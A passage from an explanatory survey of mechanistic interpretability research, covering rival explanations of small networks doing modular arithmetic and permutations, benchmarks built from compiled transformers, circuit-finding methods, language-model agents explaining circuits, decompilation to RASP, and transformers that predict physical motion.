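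Wu and colleagues then tested the accounts with compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy with less computation than trying every input. They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0 percent for every network. The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it leaves out how the neurons do the multiplication. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers found specific ways in which many of these departed from the account.

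A guarantee of 0 percent isn't strong evidence that the coset account is false, because whoever turns the informal account into a proof may make the proof more pessimistic than necessary. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results again appeared to support cosets. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than they first seemed.

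### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Earlier work seemed to show that networks use one algorithm for shuffles and at least two for addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a single algorithm covers both the clock and the pizza and is closely related to the coset circuits.

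They start with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, and the theorem guarantees a unique answer because 91 is 7 × 13 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

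A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors and so no useful cosets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, and neuron 0 from Nanda and colleagues' network is an example. A cosine of its frequency is highest at 0, 35, 78 and other inputs that look arbitrary but are all a few steps of 35 from 0, forwards or backwards, modulo 113. (The step is 35 because 42 × 35 is one more than a multiple of 113.) If we rearrange the dial so that 35 comes next to 0, 70 next to 35 and so on, the 42 cycles become a wave with one peak. The numbers near the peak form an approximate coset.

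Each frequency thus gives a rough location for the answer on its own rearranged dial, and the right answer is the only one that scores highly on all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, n is the modulus, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with a probability of at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm. For a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the formula asks for 4 frequencies when n is 113, and only 12 when n is ten thousand times larger. In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The prediction is for networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Simpler networks learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which is every frequency available.

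### Rivals or levels of description?

Two accounts of a network are rivals if they predict different results for some intervention. If every intervention in one account translates into the other with the same result, they are one explanation at two levels of detail.

By this standard, the clock and the pizza are rivals, because someone can test between them by keeping one circle, asking for the sum of two nearly opposite numbers and checking whether the score falls sharply. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem isn't a rival to either, because it doesn't specify how a network combines its two inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a graph-searching method that programmers can write in several ways. The description still rules some networks out, unlike "it finds the right answer", which is true of every successful network. It would be false of a network that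 had memorised its answers, and it predicts how many frequencies a network will need.

The best level of explanation depends on the question. The theorem is the right level for working out how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. But it is too general for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because that depends on whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

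The dispute about shuffles is harder to classify. Wu and colleagues proved that the two accounts are compatible as descriptions of single neurons, but the accounts conflict as algorithms because only one includes a step in which the network multiplies matrices. A test that distinguishes them has to disturb the way the neurons combine the two shuffles, as the absolute-value experiment did. Swapping the supposed matrix product in the hidden layer for the product from another pair of shuffles wouldn't be enough. The output layer comes straight after the hidden layer, so replacing the hidden activations with those from another pair would produce that pair's answer under either account.

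### When the analyst picks the wrong basis

Sometimes researchers find no algorithm because they have described the network in unsuitable terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime, for example, seemed to have no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that earlier studies had found every frequency in these networks, whereas networks that add use only a few.

Nguyen trained the same type of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings, to multiply modulo 113. He then ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and looked for waves. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6, and a number's logarithm is the exponent that produces it.

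| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm (base 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we add their logarithms to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons had more than 85 percent of its strength at a single frequency. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by logarithm, 496 of them did, and four frequencies stood out in the embeddings where none had before. The network appears to add logarithms by adding angles, as on a clock. One of the four frequencies, 56, alternates between two values, so it records whether a number's logarithm is even or odd, which is equivalent to whether the number is a perfect square modulo 113.

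Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations. He doesn't report interventions like those that confirmed the algorithm for addition, so the later steps are less certain. He found the same kind of pattern for ten primes, and for about 80 percent of the random starting points he tried with the prime 113.

Before this, no concept known to the people studying the network fitted it, although the one that did fit has been in number theory textbooks for two centuries. When no known concept seems to fit a network, the reason may therefore be the researchers' choice of basis, which is the set of elementary patterns they break the activations into.

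Changing the basis can also create false discoveries. There are an enormous number of ways to reorder 112 numbers, and some of them would make almost any list of activations look like a smooth wave. Nguyen's order is credible because the mathematics of multiplication fixes it before anyone looks at the network. (Using a base other than 3 only renames the frequencies.)

Multiplication needs more than one basis when the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3, and the numbers don't form a group. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied this problem mainly with a network that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sort the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication does form a group, though the number that leaves the others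 unchanged may not be 1. Modulo 15, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 form one class. Multiplying any of these by 6 leaves it unchanged, and multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 12 because 12 × 3 is 36, or 6.

Chen and colleagues propose that the network first finds the class the product belongs to, then scores the candidates in that class. When they analysed the embeddings class by class, a minority of the frequencies accounted for over 94 percent of the strength in each of the larger classes. They also report that attention depends on the class, and that waves within the classes explain a large part of the final scores. The method covers only moduli not divisible by any square number above 1, about 61 percent of whole numbers.

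### How many explanations fit one network

In the disputes so far, researchers compared two or three accounts that people had happened to think of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for a computer to search the possible explanations systematically. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. This function can be built from simpler logical operations in many ways. A network could check that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits are not both 1, or it could look for "1, 0" and "0, 1" separately and accept either.

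Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual research strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, then work out what its neurons compute. The search found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network where interchange interventions (swapping in activations from another input) always have the predicted effect. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

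The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

| Network | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| The "exclusive or" example | 45,543 | 159 |
| Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer different algorithms fit than these totals suggest, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. A circuit that can do the task alone may also be one the full network doesn't depend on. Two bits have only four combinations, which gives very little data for ruling out explanations. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several logical operations at once, probably because it had fewer spare neurons. But two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly on one network, so passing it can't establish that an algorithm is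 the only correct one. The problem also persisted in a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, where they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues mention that one could accept multiple explanations of a network, as long as each helps people predict or control it. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. This is a good reason to accept explanations that predict the same result for every intervention, but not those that agree only on the interventions somebody has tried.

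### Limiting the map

Sutter and colleagues proved that any network can match any algorithm if the map between them may be arbitrarily complicated, and they also showed this happening in practice. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". With a sufficiently flexible map, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Interchange interventions on these models came out as predicted 100 percent of the time. The method also worked on the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task.

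The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations in the network. Roughly speaking, a flexible map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and set the activations to values that produce the required output, so the match reflects the map's computation.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The modular multiplication network suggests that linearity may be the wrong requirement, because the danger of a map depends on how freely it can adapt to the data. Ordering numbers by their logarithms is a very non-linear change, but it is harmless because nobody adjusted it to fit the network.

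Researchers could therefore report how complex a map each algorithm needs and compare it with the map a random network needs, much as they compare probes on trained and random representations. In support of this approach, Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the map's complexity seems to indicate something about what the network has learned.

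### Testing whether two networks work the same way

Researchers may sometimes need to know only whether two networks use the same algorithm, not what the algorithm is. For example, a company that understood a small model could apply the explanation to a large one if both used the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this, based on the idea that two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both.

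One way to compare two models' algorithms is to make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter to the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. The next step is to measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The two models score close to 1 if a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model's, and close to 0 if the similarities clearly show which model each variant came from.

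They first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how different the algorithms were.

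They then used the test about John and Mary on GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier researchers had found to use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families, and 0.13 for pairs from different families. Two of those cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

The test avoids having to choose among thousands of interpretations, but it still requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter, which means finding a circuit first. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest there may be many circuits to choose from. The score also depends on linear similarity, so it could fail to recognize that two networks run the same algorithm if they encode numbers differently. Clock and pizza networks would be a good next test case because they are equally accurate and their difference is already well understood.

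### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists in other fields often have several theories that fit the data and choose among them for other reasons. *Evaluating Explanations* collects these reasons from the philosophy of science and calls them explanatory virtues. Its opening example is the dispute over representations and cosets.

Simplicity is the most familiar virtue of an explanation, but it can be measured by the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. They also reasonably doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

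Unification is more helpful here. An explanation unifies observations if it predicts how they go together, beyond what it predicts about each one separately. With E for the explanation and x₁, x₂ and so on for the observations, the paper measures this as the expected value of

log [ P(x₁, x₂, … given E) / (P(x₁ given E) × P(x₂ given E) × …) ]

If E treats the observations as unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the measure is 0. Wu and colleagues' account does well by this standard because the same set of points explains why neurons are constant on cosets, why each neuron uses a single representation, and why networks learn some representations more often than others.

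The paper also recommends explanations that are hard to vary, an idea it takes from David Deutsch. Such an explanation can't be adjusted slightly to fit better without becoming more complicated. Adding a factor that weakens the score when a and b are far apart would make the clock formula fit Zhong and colleagues' second network, but any other factor could have gone in its place. In the pizza, the factor follows from averaging two points on a circle. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of the four waves that treats a and b alike must contain this factor, so its absence would count against the pizza explanation.

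None of these virtues guarantees that an explanation is true, and we can use them only to compare explanations that somebody has already proposed. Both sides of the dispute about shuffles had overlooked the account that now looks best. Wu and colleagues found gaps in that account when they tried to prove that it worked and could not do so for about half of the networks.

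## Whether interpretability methods can recover the known algorithm of a compiled transformer

The dispute about shuffles was hard to settle because nobody could look up the right answer. Someone who finds a circuit in an ordinary network can check it only by running more experiments on that network or by comparing it with a circuit that other people found by hand, which may be wrong. Many researchers have used a GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary as their standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2's components one at a time and found that some outside the accepted circuit affected the output more than some inside it. One component in the first layer changed the output 99.9 percent of the time, but the accepted circuit leaves it out because the original study didn't examine it. A method that correctly identified this component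 could therefore receive a lower score.

Researchers can get around the problem by writing an algorithm first and compiling it into a transformer, so they know which algorithm the network runs before they test a method on it.

### From a program to weights

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, like an MLP layer. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages a value over the marked positions. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, one of several attention mechanisms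 that run in parallel in a layer.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the program runs as follows.

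| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to each selected position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network carries 14 numbers at each position, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds the final fraction. An MLP layer looks up the token and writes is_x. An attention head then gives each selected position a score of 100 and the others 0. An exponential function turns these scores into attention weights, so the selected positions share the attention equally and the others get almost none.

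Counting takes an extra step because attention can only average. To count how often each token occurs, a program selects all positions with the same token, and the compiled head also attends to a marker at the start of the input. In "x a c x", the head at either "x" gives 1/3 of its attention to each of the two x's and 1/3 to the marker. An MLP layer then divides 1 by the marker's share and subtracts 1, which gives 2, the number of x's.

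### What compression did to a known program

Tracr wastes space by storing every variable in a program in its own set of numbers, while trained networks usually pack their features more tightly, in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a linear map that compressed the compiled network's list of numbers into a shorter one, and left all the other weights unchanged.

The fraction program worked as well with 6 numbers as with 14. With 8, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own directions. The map discarded the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses, and packed the positions into overlapping directions.

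The result was less clear for a sorting program, which works out each number's place in the sorted list and then moves the number there. The compiled network stores the place as a row of switches, one for each possible place, with only one switched on. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store the place as a single number. The training had rewarded a match with the original network at every layer, yet the similarity between the two networks' layer outputs stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction.

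An interpretability method that found the single number would have described the compressed network correctly, even though its answer didn't match the program. Even light training can therefore make the program unreliable as ground truth, and anyone who wants more realistic networks has to check that they still follow the program.

### More natural networks with a known circuit

The main objection to tests on compiled transformers is that their weights are much tidier than learned weights. Most are zero and no features overlap, so a method might succeed by exploiting this tidiness.

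Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by training new transformers to follow the compiled ones. They gave each network up to four attention heads per layer, more than the program needed, and assigned each step of the program to a particular component. Training then rewarded the network for three things:

1. It gives the right output.
2. When the researchers swap in a program component's activations from another input, the output changes as it would in the compiled network.
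3. When they do the same to a component outside the program, the output doesn't change.

An earlier training method imposed only the first two requirements. Networks trained with it passed the interchange tests, but components outside the circuit still affected their outputs. Sun and Toneva tested whether two networks share an algorithm, and used the stricter method to make 100 variants of each of the six programs in that test.

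The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. For the fraction program, the difference from the ordinary network's distribution, by a standard measure, was 6.87 for the compiled weights and 0.16 for the new ones. The new networks also responded more like ordinary ones when Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a circuit-finding method had rejected.

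The known circuits are still an imperfect standard for testing interpretability methods. Replacing a component outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect, but replacing it with zeros sometimes had a large one. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of the outside components noticeably changed the output on at least 75 percent of inputs when zeroed. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The training method probably explains much of the effect, since it lets an outside component contribute a constant that later layers come to rely on. If so, the known circuit correctly describes what varies with the input but omits constants that the network needs to work.

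### How well methods find the circuit

Circuit-finding methods rank the connections between components by importance. The most direct is exact patching, which replaces the value passed along one connection with the value from another input and measures how much the output changes. A version called ACDC works backwards from the output and removes connections that make little difference. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Other methods train a mask that switches off as many connections as possible without changing the network's behaviour.

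On 16 of the InterpBench networks, ACDC clearly outperformed basic attribution patching and a method that masks whole components. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a difference between ACDC and the masking method, so knowing the true circuits helped distinguish them. An improved form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

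Gupta and colleagues trained these networks until they passed every test perfectly, which left very small gradients. Basic attribution patching relies on gradients, so this peculiarity of the networks may explain why it did badly.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a wider comparison that included one network trained to follow a known circuit for the John and Mary task. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing should give about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so there they measured how much the behaviour of each method's circuits differs from the whole model's, averaged over many circuit sizes.

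| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2, same task (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, averaged over steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, replacing with the mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, replacing with another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Similarity between components' outputs and inputs | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
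| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 but last on the known circuit, where it scored below a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. The random ranking scored 0.44, which also suggests that a score from one small network is imprecise. But if the reversal is real, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour very well without containing the connections that the model was built to use.

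Other teams have since competed on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

### Whether language models can explain the parts

Explaining a circuit requires working out what each component does, as well as which connections are important. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language model agents the task of working out what components do, using 84 InterpBench networks with 163 components in total. An agent received a circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it made observations, proposed a role, tested the proposal by intervention, and tried again if the test refuted it.

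The agents had to sort each component into one of five types, describe it in words, and say what the whole network does. The table also gives the share of their code runs that succeeded.

| Model | Types right | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks right | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
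| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first and third scores are less impressive than they look. One of the five types covers 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44 percent of the time. An agent can also guess the task from the examples. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude the same information without the fixed procedure, it identified the task just as often, even though it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases and never loaded the network in 4.

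The descriptions are a better test of whether an agent understood the inside of the network, and their best score was 0.59. The stronger models' first guesses usually followed from what they had observed, and most failures came later. GPT-5.4, for example, designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the coding failures are probably the result least likely to hold for newer models. Incomplete tests are a more serious problem. In one network that detects spam words, an agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words, then planned an experiment that didn't test this.

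### Whether the results carry over

Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for trusting a method on real models. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such small networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is a reasonable presumption, but a method may fail on a compiled model because it depends on something that only ordinary networks have, such as usable gradients. Some methods can't be tested this way. Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders, because networks that do a single task have too few features for a meaningful result.

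Success on a benchmark may not carry over to an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues also ran three of their agents on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini's descriptions had scored highest on the benchmark. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activations matched the answer. In Llama, some components have activations that match the answer but little effect on it, and others duplicate work done elsewhere. The test covered only one circuit, and the researchers had to establish the correct roles through their own interventions. It still suggests that a benchmark should include misleading signals and backup components, which a small network with a clean circuit mostly lacks.

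An agent is less likely to have seen an explanation of a compiled program than of a famous circuit. If it studies a famous circuit, it may remember the published explanation, so Khan and colleagues left the John and Mary circuit out of their benchmark.

### Reading a program out of a trained network

People can compile programs into transformers, and perhaps they can also decompile transformers into programs. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) is one of several attempts to recover RASP programs from compiled weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues attempted the harder task of decompiling small transformers that they had trained in the usual way.

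They first rewrite the network as a program in a variant of RASP, with a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its activations. The program is correct but too long to be useful to a reader, with 16,201,616 lines for one four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The researchers then remove everything that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replace tables of numbers with simple instructions such as "same token" or "previous position". This reduced that program to three lines, which calculate each character's share of the string and choose the largest. They count a decompilation as successful if the final program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

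The sorting network shows that a trained transformer may not use the program a person would compile. Tracr's example calculates each number's place in the sorted list. The trained network writes its answer one number at a time, each time looking for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, then 9, 10 and 15. After 15, the list has no larger number, so the network's attention spreads over the whole list, and a later step treats this as the signal to stop. The difference is partly due to the format of the answer, but the network learned this method without being programmed to use it.

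Another network learned a counting method close to Tracr's. Its task is to predict which brackets may come next in a string where at most four can be open at once. Attention gives it only the share of each symbol, so it uses the start marker's share as the unit for counting. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The opening share exceeds the closing share by the marker's share, so one bracket is open. The network allows another opening bracket as long as the excess is less than four times the marker's share.

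Decompilation worked mainly for networks that still gave right answers on inputs up to three times as long as any in training. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network generalized to these longer inputs, and on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule) where one did. It failed on all six tasks where no network generalized. Huang and colleagues interpret these six failures as a finding about the networks, which probably rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program describes.

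They may be right, but the method can also miss a program that exists. It decompiled bracket networks for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, because the linear replacement for the normalisation steps didn't work there. A failed decompilation is weak evidence that a network has no readable algorithm. A successful decompilation is stronger evidence of a network's algorithm than matching outputs alone, because most of the program consists of pieces of the network's own computation. But the researchers refit some MLP steps to reproduce the network's outputs, and those steps may not match what the original layers do.

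They don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is varied. The model might contain readable programs for particular tasks, but nobody has yet tested this method on a language model.

### Training networks to be readable

Developers could also make a network readable from the start. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) built on Tracr by training transformers to learn programs that people would otherwise write. They restricted the networks to discrete representations and attention, which are easier to translate into code than continuous values. Barez and colleagues call this family of methods interpretability by design, and it also includes OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025). Most of the weights in these transformers are zero, so each component has fewer connections for a person to trace.

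Restrictions like these may reduce performance, because they leave the network fewer ways to fit its data. The scattering network, for example, lost some accuracy when a penalty kept its filters close to wavelets. A restriction that makes an algorithm easier to read may also change which algorithm the network learns. Fixing the attention in a small transformer changed its method of addition from the clock to the pizza. Such a change matters little to a developer who plans to use the readable network itself, but it matters a lot to someone who hopes to learn from it how an ordinary network works.

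### Algorithms that nobody would write

Researchers wrote the programs in *Tracr*, and GPT-4 wrote 26 of those in InterpBench. The programs perform tasks such as sorting, counting, and detecting spam, and are written in a language designed to make them easy to read. Before anyone had studied modular addition networks, a person asked for a program that adds modulo 113 would probably not have thought of using cosines, so a benchmark of this kind would have left out the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

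This limits some of the results more than others. A method that ranks connections doesn't need to name what they do, so a good score on a familiar program is some reason to expect it to find the right parts of an unfamiliar one. An agent that writes descriptions depends much more on the concepts it has already learned. It may recognise a spam detector from a few clues but be unable to identify a new algorithm that way.

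Researchers could test interpretability methods on algorithms that match no human concept by compiling randomly generated programs into transformers, with arbitrary lookup tables in place of familiar functions. They would know every step of each program, but no everyday description would fit it. An agent would have to explain the network well enough for someone who had read only the explanation to predict its output on new inputs.

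## Whether networks that predict physics have learned the physical law

In physics, researchers can know what a good explanation would look like without writing the network's algorithm. They choose a law, simulate the motion it produces and train a network to predict that motion. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and covers every planet, so researchers have a short human account to compare with what the network has learned. An accurate network might use that law, another method that also works, or neither.

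In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict planets' positions accurately before anyone knew the law of gravity. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Astronomers can predict a planet's next position from either account, but they need Newton's to work out how another planet's pull changes its path.

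Sometimes a network can't learn the physical law because its training data fit more than one. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows with distance. In suitable units, both forces have strength 1 at distance 1, and an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either. Even a perfect, endless recording of this orbit would fit both forces, so a network trained only on it couldn't be expected to learn Newton's law. The forces can be distinguished if the object instead starts at rest at distance 2, where gravity pulls it inwards with strength 1/4 and the spring with strength 2. After 0.4 units of time, it is at distance 1.98 under gravity and 1.84 under the spring force.

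### A network that predicts a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on the simple harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring without friction. Each network receives the mass's position x and velocity v at equal time steps and predicts the next pair. The frequency ω and the time step Δt vary between sequences, so the network must infer what it needs for the prediction from the earlier points.

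The law says that the acceleration is −ω²x. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three ways to get from this law to the next position. A linear multistep method combines values and rates of change from several earlier steps. A Taylor expansion starts from the latest point and adds corrections for velocity, acceleration and so on. The matrix exponential gives the exact answer in one step:

xₙ₊₁ = cos(ωΔt) xₙ + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) vₙ
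vₙ₊₁ = −ω sin(ωΔt) xₙ + cos(ωΔt) vₙ

The four coefficients form the two-by-two matrix e^(AΔt), where A expresses the law. The rows of A are (0, 1) and (−ω², 0), because position changes at the rate v and velocity at the rate −ω²x.

Suppose ω is 2, the step is 0.5, and the mass starts at rest at position 1. Then ωΔt is 1, so after one step the position is cos 1, or 0.54, and the velocity is −2 sin 1, or −1.68. A third-order Taylor expansion gives a position of 0.5, which is close. After a step of half a period, the true position is −1, but the same expansion gives −3.93. The training data included steps as long as a whole period, so a network that relied on such approximations would often have been badly wrong.

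Each method needs a quantity that isn't in the input, such as the matrix above. Kantamneni and colleagues say a network uses a method if it meets four criteria:

1. A probe can read the method's quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that represent the quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity accounts for most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the predictions as the method says it should.

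For the fourth criterion, they fitted a linear map from the quantity to a layer's activations, replaced the real activations with the map's output, and ran the rest of the network. The first and third rows of the table give the highest score among the networks.

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
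| Correlation between representation and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

They also recomputed the matrix for a different Δt and inserted the result. In the two networks they show, the predictions followed the change best with the matrix exponential method. The other two methods probably score as well as they do because their quantities are mathematically related to the matrix. Artificial activations built from the matrix alone gave those methods similar scores.

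This is good evidence for the matrix exponential over its two rivals. It is weaker evidence that the networks use the matrix exponential at all, because beating a guess of the average is a low bar and there are other candidates. For example, a frictionless oscillator also obeys

xₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ωΔt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁

which continues the example above from 1 and 0.54 to −0.42, the correct value. A network using this rule would need only one number, cos(ωΔt). That number is also in the matrix, so activations rebuilt from the matrix would contain it and the intervention would succeed anyway. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule out other methods working alongside the matrix exponential.

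The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and the share of activations it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. All three methods together explained less than a quarter of the activations. Yet transformers trained only on springs that swing before they stop could also predict the motion of springs with so much friction that they never swing. The textbook solution includes waves in the first case but only exponentials in the second, so the networks probably have some method that covers both.

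### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a much larger transformer, with 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicts the next positions of the planets and their sun from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions account for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the true positions.

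Vafa and colleagues tested the network by how it learns new tasks, without looking inside it. A physicist who sees a few measurements of some unfamiliar property of a planet will try to relate it to the planet's mass, distance and speed. The patterns that a learner tends to extend from a few examples are its inductive bias, and the researchers call their test an inductive-bias probe. (Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it retrains the network.) It works as follows:

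1. Choose the quantities that determine the motion under the proposed law, called the state. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The label in each dataset is a different simple function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record how similar their predictions are for each pair of orbits.
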